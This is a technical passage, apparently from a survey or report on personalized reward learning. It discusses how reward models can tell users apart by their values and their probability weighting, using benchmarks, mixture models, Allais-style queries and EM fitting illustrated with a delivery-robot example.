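*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), tests whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high scores for accuracy and relevance, but for covering the user's points, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

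The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. It received only the question and the two answers, so part of this score must come from points that most people would want covered. With the user's list as well, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

Personalized reward models did worse. Ma and colleagues fitted several on the same language model with 8 billion parameters. Variational preference learning scored 58–67%, and a plain Bradley–Terry model scored 58–61%. PAL, which like LoRe gives each user weights on shared components, scored close to 50%. With a smaller language model, the Bradley–Terry model was instead well ahead of variational preference learning, at 69–71% compared with 54–57%.

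These results are weak evidence against the personalized methods because the benchmark has only one question per user. Variational preference learning normally infers $z$ from a series of choices, and PAL normally learns each user's weights from that user's data. Ma and colleagues had to replace both procedures with a network that reads a text profile. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can predict from a description what content would interest a user. A model could get every question right without representing its users' attitudes to risk.

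### Differences in noise

Another way to explain disagreement is to say that everyone has the same reward but some people choose less reliably. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a model of this kind:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x_i) = \sigma\big(\beta(x_i)\,[r(a) - r(b)]\big)$$

Choice sensitivity depends on the annotator's observed traits $x_i$, such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots. The learner alternates between improving the reward with $\beta$ fixed and improving $\beta$ with the reward fixed.

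They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Estimated sensitivity was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with chatbots. Fluent English made almost no difference (0.01). They then used the model's margins of error to pick answers cautiously, ranking them by the lowest plausible reward instead of the best estimate. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model scored the cautious picks higher. This supports the cautious rule, but it doesn't show that the annotators differ in reliability rather than in what they want.

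The robot example shows how wrong a noise model can be about a minority of users. Suppose 80% of users are weighting users, so that a pooled learner puts the longest acceptable detour at about 7 minutes for a 1% risk. By that standard, a 4-minute detour is 3 minutes better than the direct route, yet linear weighters accept it only 18% of the time. If an observed trait distinguishes them from other users, the sensitivity that best explains their answers to this offer is −0.5, although their true sensitivity is +0.5. Liu and colleagues' model allows negative values and classes them as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, so it would give that label to linear weighters, who weight probabilities exactly as stated.

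### Learners tested on risky choices

Two recent models do use choices between uncertain options. The first, from *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026), is a transformer that takes some of a new person's comparisons as input and predicts the next one without retraining. The paper's "human types" are groups of people with the same reward function.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can remain biased about some people however many of their comparisons it is given. They conclude that adapting to new people from comparisons alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof doesn't establish this. The bias arises because their network averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the average, and no single rule of this kind works for every reward function. With enough varied comparisons from the new person,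 an ordinary logistic regression would recover the reward weights.

Their remedy is to record how long each decision takes, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In the model they use,

$$r(a) - r(b) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{response time}]}$$

where a choice of $a$ counts as $+1$ and a choice of $b$ as $-1$. For simulated people unlike any in the training data, response times raised the simplified transformer's accuracy from 78% to 89%.

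The paper also uses real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. Each person received one of the two foods in the pair they picked, selected at random. Given 16 earlier choices, a small language model (GPT-2) predicted new people's choices correctly 63% of the time without response times and 71% with them. These are choices under risk, but the odds are always 50/50, so they can't show how a person's weighting of outcomes changes with probability. At 50%, the robot's two types differ only slightly, with weights of 0.45 and 0.50. Someone who avoids pairs that contain a disliked food might be weighting the bad outcome heavily or might just strongly dislike that food.

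The other model comes from travel research and is much closer in structure to a learner with risk types. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who chose repeatedly between two routes in Sydney. One route always took 5 minutes. The other had a 60% chance of taking 2 minutes and a 40% chance of taking 7, for an average of 4. The drivers knew the range but had to learn the odds from experience. Each made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they sat through the actual travel time, and ten in an online questionnaire.

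In the model, a driver of class $k$ expects the uncertain route to take $Q_t$ minutes and revises this after a trip that took $T_t$ minutes:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha_k\,(T_t - Q_t)$$

The learning rate $\alpha_k$ is the weight a driver gives to the latest trip. With a learning rate of 0.5, a driver who expected 4.5 minutes and took 7 would next expect 5.75 minutes and would lean towards the reliable route. With a rate of 0.1, the new expectation would be 4.75 minutes, and the uncertain route would still look faster. Each class also has its own choice sensitivity, which can differ between the simulator and the questionnaire, and its own bias towards one of the routes.

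The likelihood of a driver's record is

$$L_i = \sum_k \mu_k(x_i) \prod_t P_k(c_{it} \mid Q_t)$$

where the class probabilities $\mu_k$ depend on traits such as age and gender. The sum stands outside the product, so a driver keeps the same class for all 20 choices. Sfeir and colleagues estimate the classes and the learning process together using variational inference, the same family of methods that Poddar and colleagues use.

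The study found three classes among 83 drivers. Drivers in the first mostly stuck with the route they currently expected to be better, though how much they did so depended on the setting. Those in the second did so in both settings, and those in the third kept exploring. A learner with risk types could use the same structure but replace the learning rule with a rule for valuing gambles.

These classes are not risk types. Expected travel time enters the model linearly, so the model can represent a dislike of uncertainty only as part of the bias towards a route. The experiment has only one gamble, with fixed odds. A driver who abandons the uncertain route after a slow trip may be learning fast, and one who avoids it from the start may be cautious or may expect it to be slow. The study also excluded participants who chose the same route every time, which is sensible when studying learning but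 could remove the people with the strongest attitudes to risk.

### How a mixture of values imitates risk types

Suppose the robot's developer fits a person-level mixture of two EU reward functions to choices at a 1% risk. The mixture sorts the users correctly and predicts their answers at this risk, but it makes the same mistake about the weighting users as an EU learner with a single user. It assigns them a collision cost of 790 minutes and therefore predicts a limit that is far too long at a 50% risk.

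Adding choices at a 10% risk would at least show the developer that the model fits badly. The weighting users' limit at that risk is 19 minutes, which implies a collision cost of 190 minutes, not the 790 implied at 1%. No single cost fits both limits, and extra classes don't help, because every weighting user faces both levels of risk. A least-squares fit to the two limits gives a cost of about 195 minutes, which is nearly right at 10% but far too low at 1%.

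MiCRo's prompt-dependent weights could hide this warning. The collision risk is part of the prompt, so the router could use one reward function with a collision penalty of 790 minutes for 1% risks and another with a penalty of 190 minutes for 10% risks. These would reproduce the weighting users' limits at both levels, as if people cared less about collisions when they became more likely. At a 50% risk, the two functions predict limits of 395 and 95 minutes. Any blend of them gives a limit between these, at least twice the true limit of 45 minutes.

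The result is different if the reward model scores a whole gamble, such as "direct route with a 1% collision risk", instead of scoring each outcome and taking the expected value. A flexible network can then learn each group's limits at every risk level in the data, whatever rule produced them. But its predictions at other risk levels need not follow that rule. The table shows the case where they follow a straight line through the limits at 1% and 10%.

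| Collision probability | Weighting user's true limit | EU class fitted to 1% and 10% | Straight line through 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 min | 0.2 min | 6.8 min |
| 1% (observed) | 7.9 min | 2.0 min | 7.9 min |
| 5% | 14.2 min | 9.8 min | 12.8 min |
| 10% (observed) | 19 min | 19.5 min | 19 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 98 min | 68 min |

The straight line predicts well between the observed levels and poorly outside them. The same method is correct everywhere for linear weighters, so all the errors would affect users who weight probabilities nonlinearly. A real network might fit a different curve, and the developer couldn't know which without data at more levels. The developer also couldn't tell from the scores why a user accepts long detours, because the scores combine how bad the user considers a collision with the weight the user puts on its probability.

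A low-rank model of whole gambles could do better if its shared functions had the right shapes. Suppose one function scores the direct route at $-100p$ and the other at $-100\,w(p)$, with $g = 0.61$. A user with $g = 0.8$, whose limit is 3.4 minutes at a 1% risk, then gets a weight of about 0.34 on the curved function and 0.66 on the straight one. The model predicts a limit of 48 minutes at a 50% risk, where the true limit is 47. This extrapolation from a single risk level works only because the shared functions already contain both weighting rules, which the model would have to learn from other users' choices across the whole range of risks.

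## Collecting choices that tell risk types apart

Even a learner with the right candidate types can't identify a user's type from questions that every type answers the same way. The data is useful only if the options have uncertain outcomes with known probabilities, those probabilities vary, and the learner knows which choices came from the same person.

### Options with uncertain outcomes

Most preference data compare finished items, such as two chatbot answers. Each option then has a single outcome with probability 1, and $w(1) = 1$ for every weighting function. A linear weighter and a weighting user with the same values therefore make the same choices, so these comparisons cannot distinguish their risk types.

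Choices between guaranteed outcomes give some information about a user's values. If the robot asks whether a 90-minute delay is worse than a collision, the answer depends on the collision cost and not on $w$. But a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to determine that cost. A user who prefers a prompt arrival to a 10-minute delay, and the delay to a collision, could have a collision cost of 11 minutes or 1,000. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks, error-free comparisons of total reward never contain enough information to find the best policies.

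Risky options can reveal values too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two types of mistake. It finds that this trade-off, which concerns values rather than decision rules, is easier to identify when the decision problem is more uncertain. In the robot example, one user might consider a collision as bad as a 50-minute delay, and another as bad as a 500-minute delay. Both refuse a 10-minute detour if there is no risk, and both accept it if a collision is otherwise certain. At a 5% risk, if both are linear weighters, only the second user accepts the detour.

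Users also have to know the probabilities. If the robot only shows a map, a user who accepts a long detour might put a large weight on a 1% risk or might think the risk is 8%.

How the robot presents a probability may also matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 360 people to choose between gambles described either by percentages or by a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Their fitted weighting parameter, which equals 1 for someone who doesn't distort probabilities, was 0.79 with percentages and 0.92 with lists. They warn against treating such estimates as precise, but it would be prudent for a robot to present risks in the same format when it asks questions and when it later seeks approval for a route.

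### More than one probability

Suppose the robot only offers choices with a 1% collision risk. A linear weighter with a collision cost of 100 minutes accepts detours of up to 1 minute, and so does a user with $g = 0.61$ and a collision cost of 12.7 minutes. No number of offers at this risk can tell them apart. At a 50% risk, the linear weighter accepts detours of up to 50 minutes, while the other user accepts only up to 5.7 minutes.

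If losses are linear and the weights follow Prelec's formula, two risk levels are enough. The longest acceptable detour is $m(p) = C\,w(p)$, where $C$ is the collision cost. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes $C$:

$$\ln\frac{m(0.5)}{m(0.01)} = 4.61^{\,g} - 0.69^{\,g}$$

The right side rises with $g$, so only one value of $g$ fits any given ratio of the two limits. A ratio of 50 gives $g = 1$, and a ratio of 5.7 gives $g = 0.61$. Once $g$ is known, the collision cost can be calculated from either limit.

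The assumption of linear losses is important here because, without it, an EU user can have the same limits at 1% and 50% as the weighting user. This happens if the EU user's dislike of a delay grows as its length to the power 2.25 and they consider a collision as bad as a 7.7-minute delay.

| Collision probability | Linear weighter, cost 100 | Weighting user, cost 12.7 | EU user with curved losses, cost 7.7 |
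|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| 10% | 10 min | 2.4 min | 2.8 min |
| 50% | 50 min | 5.7 min | 5.7 min |
| 100% | 100 min | 12.7 min | 7.7 min |

A third question at 10% would hardly help, because the two limits differ by less than half a minute. A question about a collision that is certain to happen separates them much better. This is a good reason to mix comparisons of finished outcomes with risky ones, and to vary the size of the losses as well as their probabilities.

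### An Allais pair for the robot

The robot can use the Allais paradox to test for probability weighting without first assuming a shape for the user's losses. It asks the user to choose between two routes, then asks again with a different outcome $z$ in the last column.

| | 10% chance | 20% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | Collision | Prompt arrival | $z$ |
| Long route | 45-minute delay | 45-minute delay | $z$ |

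In the first query, $z$ is a 45-minute delay, so the long route is certain to be 45 minutes late. In the second, $z$ is an on-time arrival. An EU user prefers the same route in both queries because $z$ cancels out, regardless of how bad they consider a collision or how curved their loss function is.

The weighting user with $g = 0.61$ and a collision cost of 100 minutes switches from the short route to the long route. In the first query, the collision has a weight of 0.190 and the delay on the short route has a weight of $w(0.80) - w(0.10) = 0.480$. This makes the short route as bad as a 40.6-minute delay, which is better than the certain 45-minute delay on the long route. In the second query, the short route is as bad as a 19.0-minute delay. The long route has a 30% chance of a delay, with a weight of 0.326, which makes it as bad as a 14.7-minute delay.

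| | Linear weighter: short | Linear weighter: long | Weighting user: short | Weighting user: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | **41.5 min** | 45 min | **40.6 min** | 45 min |
| Second query | **10 min** | 13.5 min | 19.0 min | **14.7 min** |

(Bold marks the route that the user prefers.)

With $\beta = 0.5$ per minute, the weighting user chooses short and then long 81% of the time, while the linear weighter does so 13% of the time. Seeing one such switch multiplies the odds that someone is a weighting user by about 6.4.

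A single offer of a 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk is about as informative as the two Allais queries, but only if the robot already knows the collision cost. An EU user with a collision cost of 790 minutes would also accept that detour, whereas any EU user would switch between the two Allais queries only by mistake. Switches from long to short give a rough measure of such mistakes, since neither EU nor this weighting curve predicts them.

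Someone who doesn't switch could still be a weighting user. With these numbers and $g = 0.61$, the switch occurs only if the collision cost is between about 77 and 123 minutes. Users with lower costs prefer the short route both times, and those with higher costs prefer the long one. The robot could therefore first ask about a collision that is certain to happen, then set the delay in the Allais pair to about 45% of the user's answer.

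To tell salience theory apart from EU, the robot would also have to ask both queries with a separate random draw for each route, as Bruhin and colleagues did in Lausanne.

### Choices linked to the same person

An Allais pair is also much less useful if different people answer the two queries. Suppose half of the users weight probabilities linearly and the other half distort them. The share choosing the short route falls from 88% in the first query to 48% in the second. This drop shows that some people violate EU, but a population in which everyone distorts probabilities, somewhat less than that half does, could produce a similar drop.

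Recording who gave each answer also helps to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous yes-or-no answers reveal only the overall split between yes and no on a question. The same split can come from people with opposite, stable preferences, from people who answer inconsistently, or from people who have no preference but must pick an answer.

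Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. Score each acceptance as $+1$ and each refusal as $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance of people's average scores on a question. Then

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D$ is the probability that two answers disagree. Suppose the robot offers the evenly mixed population a 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk. About 53% of answers are acceptances. Two answers from different users disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same user disagree only 26% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0.48. If everyone accepted at random with a probability of 53%, the acceptance rate would be the same, but both disagreement rates would be 50%.

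The result assumes that a person's type doesn't change between the two answers, that the answers are independent given that type, and that people without a preference choose either option with equal probability. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably violate the second assumption, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues also show that letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference, and they check their results on synthetic data.

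The theorem covers lasting differences of any origin, so it cannot distinguish differences in values from differences in decision rules. Two groups of linear weighters, with collision penalties of 100 and 790 minutes, would together give almost exactly the same pattern of repeated answers to this offer as groups with different decision rules.

### When anonymous choices are enough

A learner can sometimes recover the types in a population without knowing who made each choice. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models. If there are at least five items and the learner knows the exact share of votes in every pairwise comparison, only one mixture fits, apart from swapping the names of the types. The exceptions have measure zero, so scores drawn at random would almost never produce one.

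Counting vote shares and unknowns makes the number five plausible. With four items, there are six vote shares, one for each pair, but seven unknowns: three free scores for each type and the mixing weight. With five items, there are ten vote shares and nine unknowns. If people choose among three items at a time, four items are enough.

Zhang and colleagues present the two types as groups with different preferences over items, but the items could also be whole gambles. EU and CPT each give a gamble a single score, so a population in which some users weight probabilities linearly and others don't is a mixture of this form. Salience theory doesn't fit because a route's value depends on the route it is compared with. Even for EU and CPT, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores can be recovered, because these models restrict them to a small family that could lie entirely among the theorem's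 exceptions. The learner would also have to examine how the recovered scores change with risk before calling either group an EU type.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that pairwise comparisons can fail to distinguish users with opposing preferences from users who choose at random. Suppose half the users want the robot to pass pedestrians quickly and half want it to pass slowly, with equal strength. Every comparison between two speeds then splits 50/50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Likewise, if 60% want high speed and 40% want low speed, every comparison splits as it would if 20% wanted high speed and 80% chose at random.

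Three-way choices distinguish a mix of users with opposite preferences from users who choose at random. Suppose the robot offers slow, medium and fast, and each step up in speed raises the score by 2 points for half the users and lowers it by 2 points for the rest. Only 12% pick medium, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to generalise this. With a single choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many users, the learner can recover the whole distribution of reward weights. The theorem assumes that

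- each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and everyone chooses by the same logistic rule;
- users' weights are independent of the options they see;
- the features can vary freely in every direction around zero;
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

This theorem is about values. It can't be extended to risk types by describing each route with two features, $p$ and $w(p)$, and letting each user weight them differently, because the third assumption requires the features to vary freely and $p$ determines $w(p)$.

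The benefit of three-way choices is less clear in practice than in theory. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. They then trained a language model for each inferred group. Accuracy for the two opposite personalities was 58% with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with binary choices. For the third personality, it was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained on ample data with the true labels reached 71% to 77%.

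They also prove that binary choices are enough if each user makes many of them. The comparisons must vary in as many independent ways as the reward has parameters, and the learner needs the user's choice probability for each one. This is feasible for a robot whose reward depends only on delays and collisions, but much harder for a chatbot's reward model with thousands of features.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) infers the underlying preference order from three-way choice patterns that can't occur under the standard logistic rule. Its model describes how people decide, but not their attitudes to risk.

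*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) contains the result closest to risk types. Its types can differ in preferences, attention or any other cause of behaviour, so the theorem covers decision rules as well as values. The analyst sees only the overall share of people who choose each option, and knows in advance which options each type might choose. Except in special cases, the share of each type can be identified if and only if each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, so there must be at least as many options as types.

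This condition lets us solve for the type shares once we know each type's choice probabilities. For example, linear weighters accept the 4-minute detour 18% of the time and weighting users accept it 88% of the time. If 74% of all users accept, then 20% of users must be linear weighters. If we didn't know the acceptance rate for each type, many different mixtures could explain the 74%. Kops and colleagues also give conditions under which choices on several occasions identify both the type shares and the choice probabilities.

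They also study a case where each type's choice depends on a random circumstance that the analyst doesn't see. With two types, two circumstances and two options, the analyst can recover each type's share only if the types choose differently in at least one circumstance. Suppose users choose without error and can see whether the collision risk is 1% or 37%, but the developer can't see which it is. Both types accept a 4-minute detour at 37%, and only weighting users accept it at 1%. If each risk occurs half the time and 90% of all offers are accepted, 80% of users must be weighting users. If the robot instead offered 20-minute detours, both types would refuse at 1% and accept at 37%, so the developer couldn't recover their shares.

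These theorems assume unlimited data, and estimating from finite data is harder. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### What linked choices add

Knowing who made each choice makes the statistical problem easier. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) groups users by how many more times each user picks each item than rejects it. These counts are much less noisy than the full list of comparisons. If there are about as many items as users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly with the square of the number of groups, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes equally large groups, randomly chosen comparisons, and Bradley–Terry scores drawn at random for each group. The result concerns values, although the items could again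 be whole gambles.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve a single policy that has to serve several user types. With feedback from every type on the same question, the learner can find the best such policy. The paper studies differences in reward, not in decision rules.

More data from similar people may not help. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models in which each user has their own weights on shared reward functions, like the low-rank models in the previous section. It proves that efficient learning requires users whose weights differ in every direction that could change the best response. The theorem assumes a finite set of users, a clear best response for each and the same logistic choice rule for everyone, so it too concerns values. But it suggests that whole-gamble models could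 have a similar problem. If every user combined the straight and curved risk functions in the same proportions, their choices would reveal only that combination, and the learner could misjudge a later user with different proportions.

### How many questions, and which ones

Risk experiments ask each person dozens or hundreds of questions, whereas the LM Arena data set has fewer than three votes per user and PRISM has about 28 comparisons per participant. Chidambaram and colleagues describe one binary choice per user as close to real-world practice. Even PRISM's 28 comparisons can't reveal how someone weights stated probabilities, because participants compare finished chatbot responses.

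A robot may not need dozens of questions per user if it has good estimates of the types from other people. Three answers made it 98% likely that Ana was a linear weighter, although that calculation assumed her collision cost and choice sensitivity were known. Everyday route choices would probably be less informative, since most involve similar, low risks, so the robot would have to ask some questions specifically to learn about its user.

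It can choose each question according to the previous answers. One standard criterion is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's type:

$$I = H\Big(\sum_m \tau_m P_m\Big) - \sum_m \tau_m H(P_m)$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the current probability of type $m$, $P_m$ is the probability that type $m$ accepts the offer, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. A question scores highly if the types would answer it differently and each would be consistent in its answer.

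Suppose the robot knows that the collision cost is 100 minutes and considers the two types equally likely. The table shows the value of an offer halfway between the two types' limits.

| Collision probability | Detour offered | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 min | 0.39 bits |
| 10% | 14.5 min | 0.54 bits |
| 37% | 37 min | 0 bits |
| 50% | 47.5 min | 0.24 bits |

Noise in this model depends on differences in minutes, so the best risk to ask about is one where the types' limits are far apart, not the rarest one. For risks below 37%, the limits are furthest apart at about 6% or 7%, where they differ by about 9 minutes. The gap is larger at very high risks, about 13 minutes at 80%, but a delivery robot would rarely face a route that dangerous.

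If the collision cost is unknown, the best question changes as the robot learns. After several offers at a 1% risk, it might have learned that the user's limit is about 1 minute. The user could be the linear weighter with a cost of 100 or the weighting user with a cost of 12.7. More offers at 1% would not help distinguish the two, but a single offer of a 28-minute detour to avoid a 50% risk would almost settle which one the user is.

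Adaptive questions separate only the types that the robot already considers possible, so they may never expose someone who ignores small risks altogether. Mixing in some randomly chosen questions would guard against this. People with different types also end up seeing different questions, which violates the independence assumption in Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem. A learner that keeps each person's full record can still use the ordinary likelihood, because the earlier answers explain why the robot asked each question. Removing the names and pooling the answers would lose that explanation.

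### When a language model supplies the labels

Developers can save money by having a language model, rather than people, compare the options. If the options are risky, the model's own attitude to risk may affect the data.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 language models the same gambles as their human participants. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, how the risks were presented and the request for an explanation. They asked each model every version ten times and compared its choices with people's and with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff.

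The models fell into two groups. Among the leading models, the choices of those trained for reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the payoff maximiser's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the correlation was below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the payoff maximiser's at only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it. No leading model's choices were close to people's, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

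Labels from a reasoning model could therefore make a population look more linear than it is. Suppose 20% of the robot's users are linear weighters, but half of the training records come from a reasoning model that answers like one. A mixture model would estimate the share of linear weighters at 60%. The developer should record which labels come from a language model and leave them out when estimating the mixing weights.

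Conversational models cause a different problem, because their choices depended strongly on which gamble came first and on whether it was framed as a gain or a loss. A learner could misclassify these effects as noise or as a reference point. Presenting every pair in both orders would reveal the order effect, but the developer would have to vary the framing to detect the framing effect.

Asking a labelling model to explain itself can also change the labels. Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models closer to the payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups. Switching to a newer labelling model could therefore change the apparent mix of risk types even if the users have not changed.

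Whether the models weight probabilities as people do is less clear. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to choices with stated percentages, the weighting parameter was 0.79 for people and between 0.80 and 0.89 for all but one of the leading models. People and models differed mainly in how consistently they chose. But the parameter for people was 0.13 under an alternative version of the theory that fitted about equally well. Three pairs of gambles are too few to settle the question, and the study did not test models as labellers for a reward learner. A developer could test a labelling model directly by giving it the same Allais pairs and range of risks as the users.

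## Fitting and checking a reward learner with risk types

A learner can jointly estimate what each user values and how that user treats probabilities if it has choices at several risk levels, linked to the people who made them. The learner described here is an unpublished design that combines the economists' person-level mixture with the Bradley–Terry rule and gives each user their own reward.

### The model

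Each user has a risk type and a set of reward weights. The robot's reward depends on two features, minutes of delay and collisions. If the penalty for a minute of delay is fixed at 1, each user's only unknown weight is the collision penalty $C$. Unlike in the model by Sun and colleagues, the weights belong to the user, and the risk type covers only the rule for valuing uncertain outcomes.

Linear weighters value a route by expected utility (EU), and weighting users value it by cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with Prelec's curve. If a detour of $d$ minutes avoids a collision risk of $p$, a user of type $m$ accepts it with probability

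$$P_m(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,C\,w_m(p) - d\,]\big)$$

where $w_m(p)$ is $p$ for the linear type and Prelec's $w(p)$ for the weighting type.

The learner sees neither the type nor the cost. The simplest way to handle an unknown cost is a list of candidate values $C_1, \dots, C_J$, for example 20 values between 10 and 1,000 minutes. Let $\mu_{mj}$ be the share of users who have type $m$ and cost $C_j$. The likelihood of user $i$'s record is then

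$$L_i = \sum_m \sum_j \mu_{mj} \prod_t P_m(c_{it} \mid C_j)$$

Each user keeps one type and one cost for the whole record. A type's mixing weight is the sum of its shares across all costs.

Listing candidate values works for one unknown weight but not for many, because five weights with 20 values each would make 3.2 million combinations. A learner with more features could instead average over random draws of the weights, as Conte and colleagues did with their risk parameters, or train an encoder, as in variational preference learning.

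### The two steps of EM

In the E-step, the learner computes how probable each combination of type and cost is for each user, given the current parameters:

$$\tau_{imj} = \frac{\mu_{mj}\, f_{imj}}{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} \mu_{nk}\, f_{ink}}, \qquad f_{imj} = \prod_t P_m(c_{it} \mid C_j)$$

Summing $\tau_{imj}$ over costs gives the user's posterior type probability. Summing it over types gives the probability of each collision cost.

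The M-step updates the shares and then the parameters that users have in common:

$$\mu_{mj}^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_{imj}, \qquad (g, \beta)^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{g,\,\beta}\; \sum_i \sum_m \sum_j \tau_{imj} \log f_{imj}$$

For any fixed $g$, the second update is a weighted logistic regression with a single coefficient, $\beta$, so the learner only has to search over one number.

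Some reward learners replace the E-step with a shortcut. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a version of EM that assigns each user entirely to one cluster and then refits each cluster to its members' choices. This exaggerates the differences between types when users have answered few questions. Suppose 27% of users are linear weighters, every collision cost is 100 minutes, and each user has answered only the 4-minute offer at a 1% risk. The shortcut puts everyone who refused in the linear group and everyone who accepted in the weighting group. The next M-step therefore fits one group that never accepts and one that always does, although the true acceptance rates are 18% and 88%. With the full E-step, someone who refused counts 71% towards the linear type and someone who accepted counts 7%. Averaged over all users, these weights come to 27%, so a correct estimate doesn't change.

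### Which parameters to share

| Parameter | Shared by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minute of delay | Everyone, fixed at 1 | Sets the unit |
| Collision cost $C$ | Nobody | Users value different things |
| Distribution of $C$ | Users of the same type | Gives a starting point for new users |
| Weighting parameter $g$ | Weighting users | A few answers can't determine it |
| Choice sensitivity $\beta$ | Everyone at first | Otherwise noise can pass for a type |

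Fixing the penalty for a minute lets the learner separate sensitivity from reward. Liu and colleagues do this by fixing part of their sensitivity formula rather than estimating it. Measuring losses in minutes also makes $\beta$ comparable between the robot's two types, which it wasn't in Lausanne.

Studies differ in how they model noise. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), which sorts people by how they revise their beliefs, gives all three of its types the same error sizes. Bruhin and colleagues estimated one sensitivity per type. Fehr-Duda and colleagues let noise vary the most, with one parameter per person for gains and another for losses, after a test rejected equal noise. They had enough data to do this because each person had valued 56 lotteries.

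If every type has its own $\beta$, the learner can assign anyone who answers erratically to a type with a low $\beta$, as may have happened with the EU type in Lausanne. If everyone has the same $\beta$, the learner becomes overconfident about careless users. A reasonable compromise is to let $\beta$ vary between users over a short list of values, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 2, with the same distribution in every type.

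Bruhin and colleagues collected demographic data, personality scores and cognitive test results, and found that people's types were unrelated to these measures. Letting the mixing weights depend on traits such as age may therefore not improve the starting guess for a new user. Traits may be better predictors of what users value than of how they treat probabilities.

### One posterior by hand

Suppose a new user refuses a 4-minute detour that would avoid a 1% risk of collision. The robot's model uses this user's true values, with a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay and $\beta$ equal to 0.5 per minute. It starts with a 27% probability that the user is the linear type and a 73% probability that the user is the weighting type, the split that Fehr-Duda and colleagues found in Beijing.

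A linear weighter's limit is 1 minute, so the probability of refusing is $\sigma(0.5 \times 3) = 0.818$. A weighting user's limit is 7.9 minutes, so the probability is $\sigma(-0.5 \times 3.9) = 0.125$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\tau_{\text{linear}} = \frac{0.27 \times 0.818}{0.27 \times 0.818 + 0.73 \times 0.125} = \frac{0.221}{0.221 + 0.091} = 0.71$$

The later updates are easier to compute with odds. The starting odds of the linear type are $0.27/0.73 = 0.37$, and each refusal multiplies them by $0.818/0.125$, or about 6.5. After one, two and three refusals the odds are 2.4, 15.8 and 104, which correspond to probabilities of 0.71, 0.94 and 0.99. If the third answer were an acceptance, the probability would fall from 0.94 to 0.77.

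### When the collision cost is unknown

The robot learns much less from the same three refusals if it doesn't know how bad this user considers a collision. Suppose the user could consider a collision equivalent to 12.7, 100 or 790 minutes, with each value equally likely for both types. The table shows the probability of each combination of type and value.

| Type and collision cost | At the start | After three refusals | After also accepting 28 minutes at a 50% risk |
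|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 12.7 | 9% | 25% | under 1% |
| Linear, 100 | 9% | 20% | 99% |
| Linear, 790 | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Weighting, 12.7 | 24% | 55% | under 1% |
| Weighting, 100 | 24% | under 1% | 1% |
| Weighting, 790 | 24% | under 1% | under 1% |

The probability of the linear type rises only from 27% to 45%, because a weighting user who hardly minds collisions would also refuse. Even ten refusals would raise it only to 52%. One acceptance at a 50% risk then identifies the user's type, since questions at two risk levels can separate how much the user minds collisions from how the user weights probabilities.

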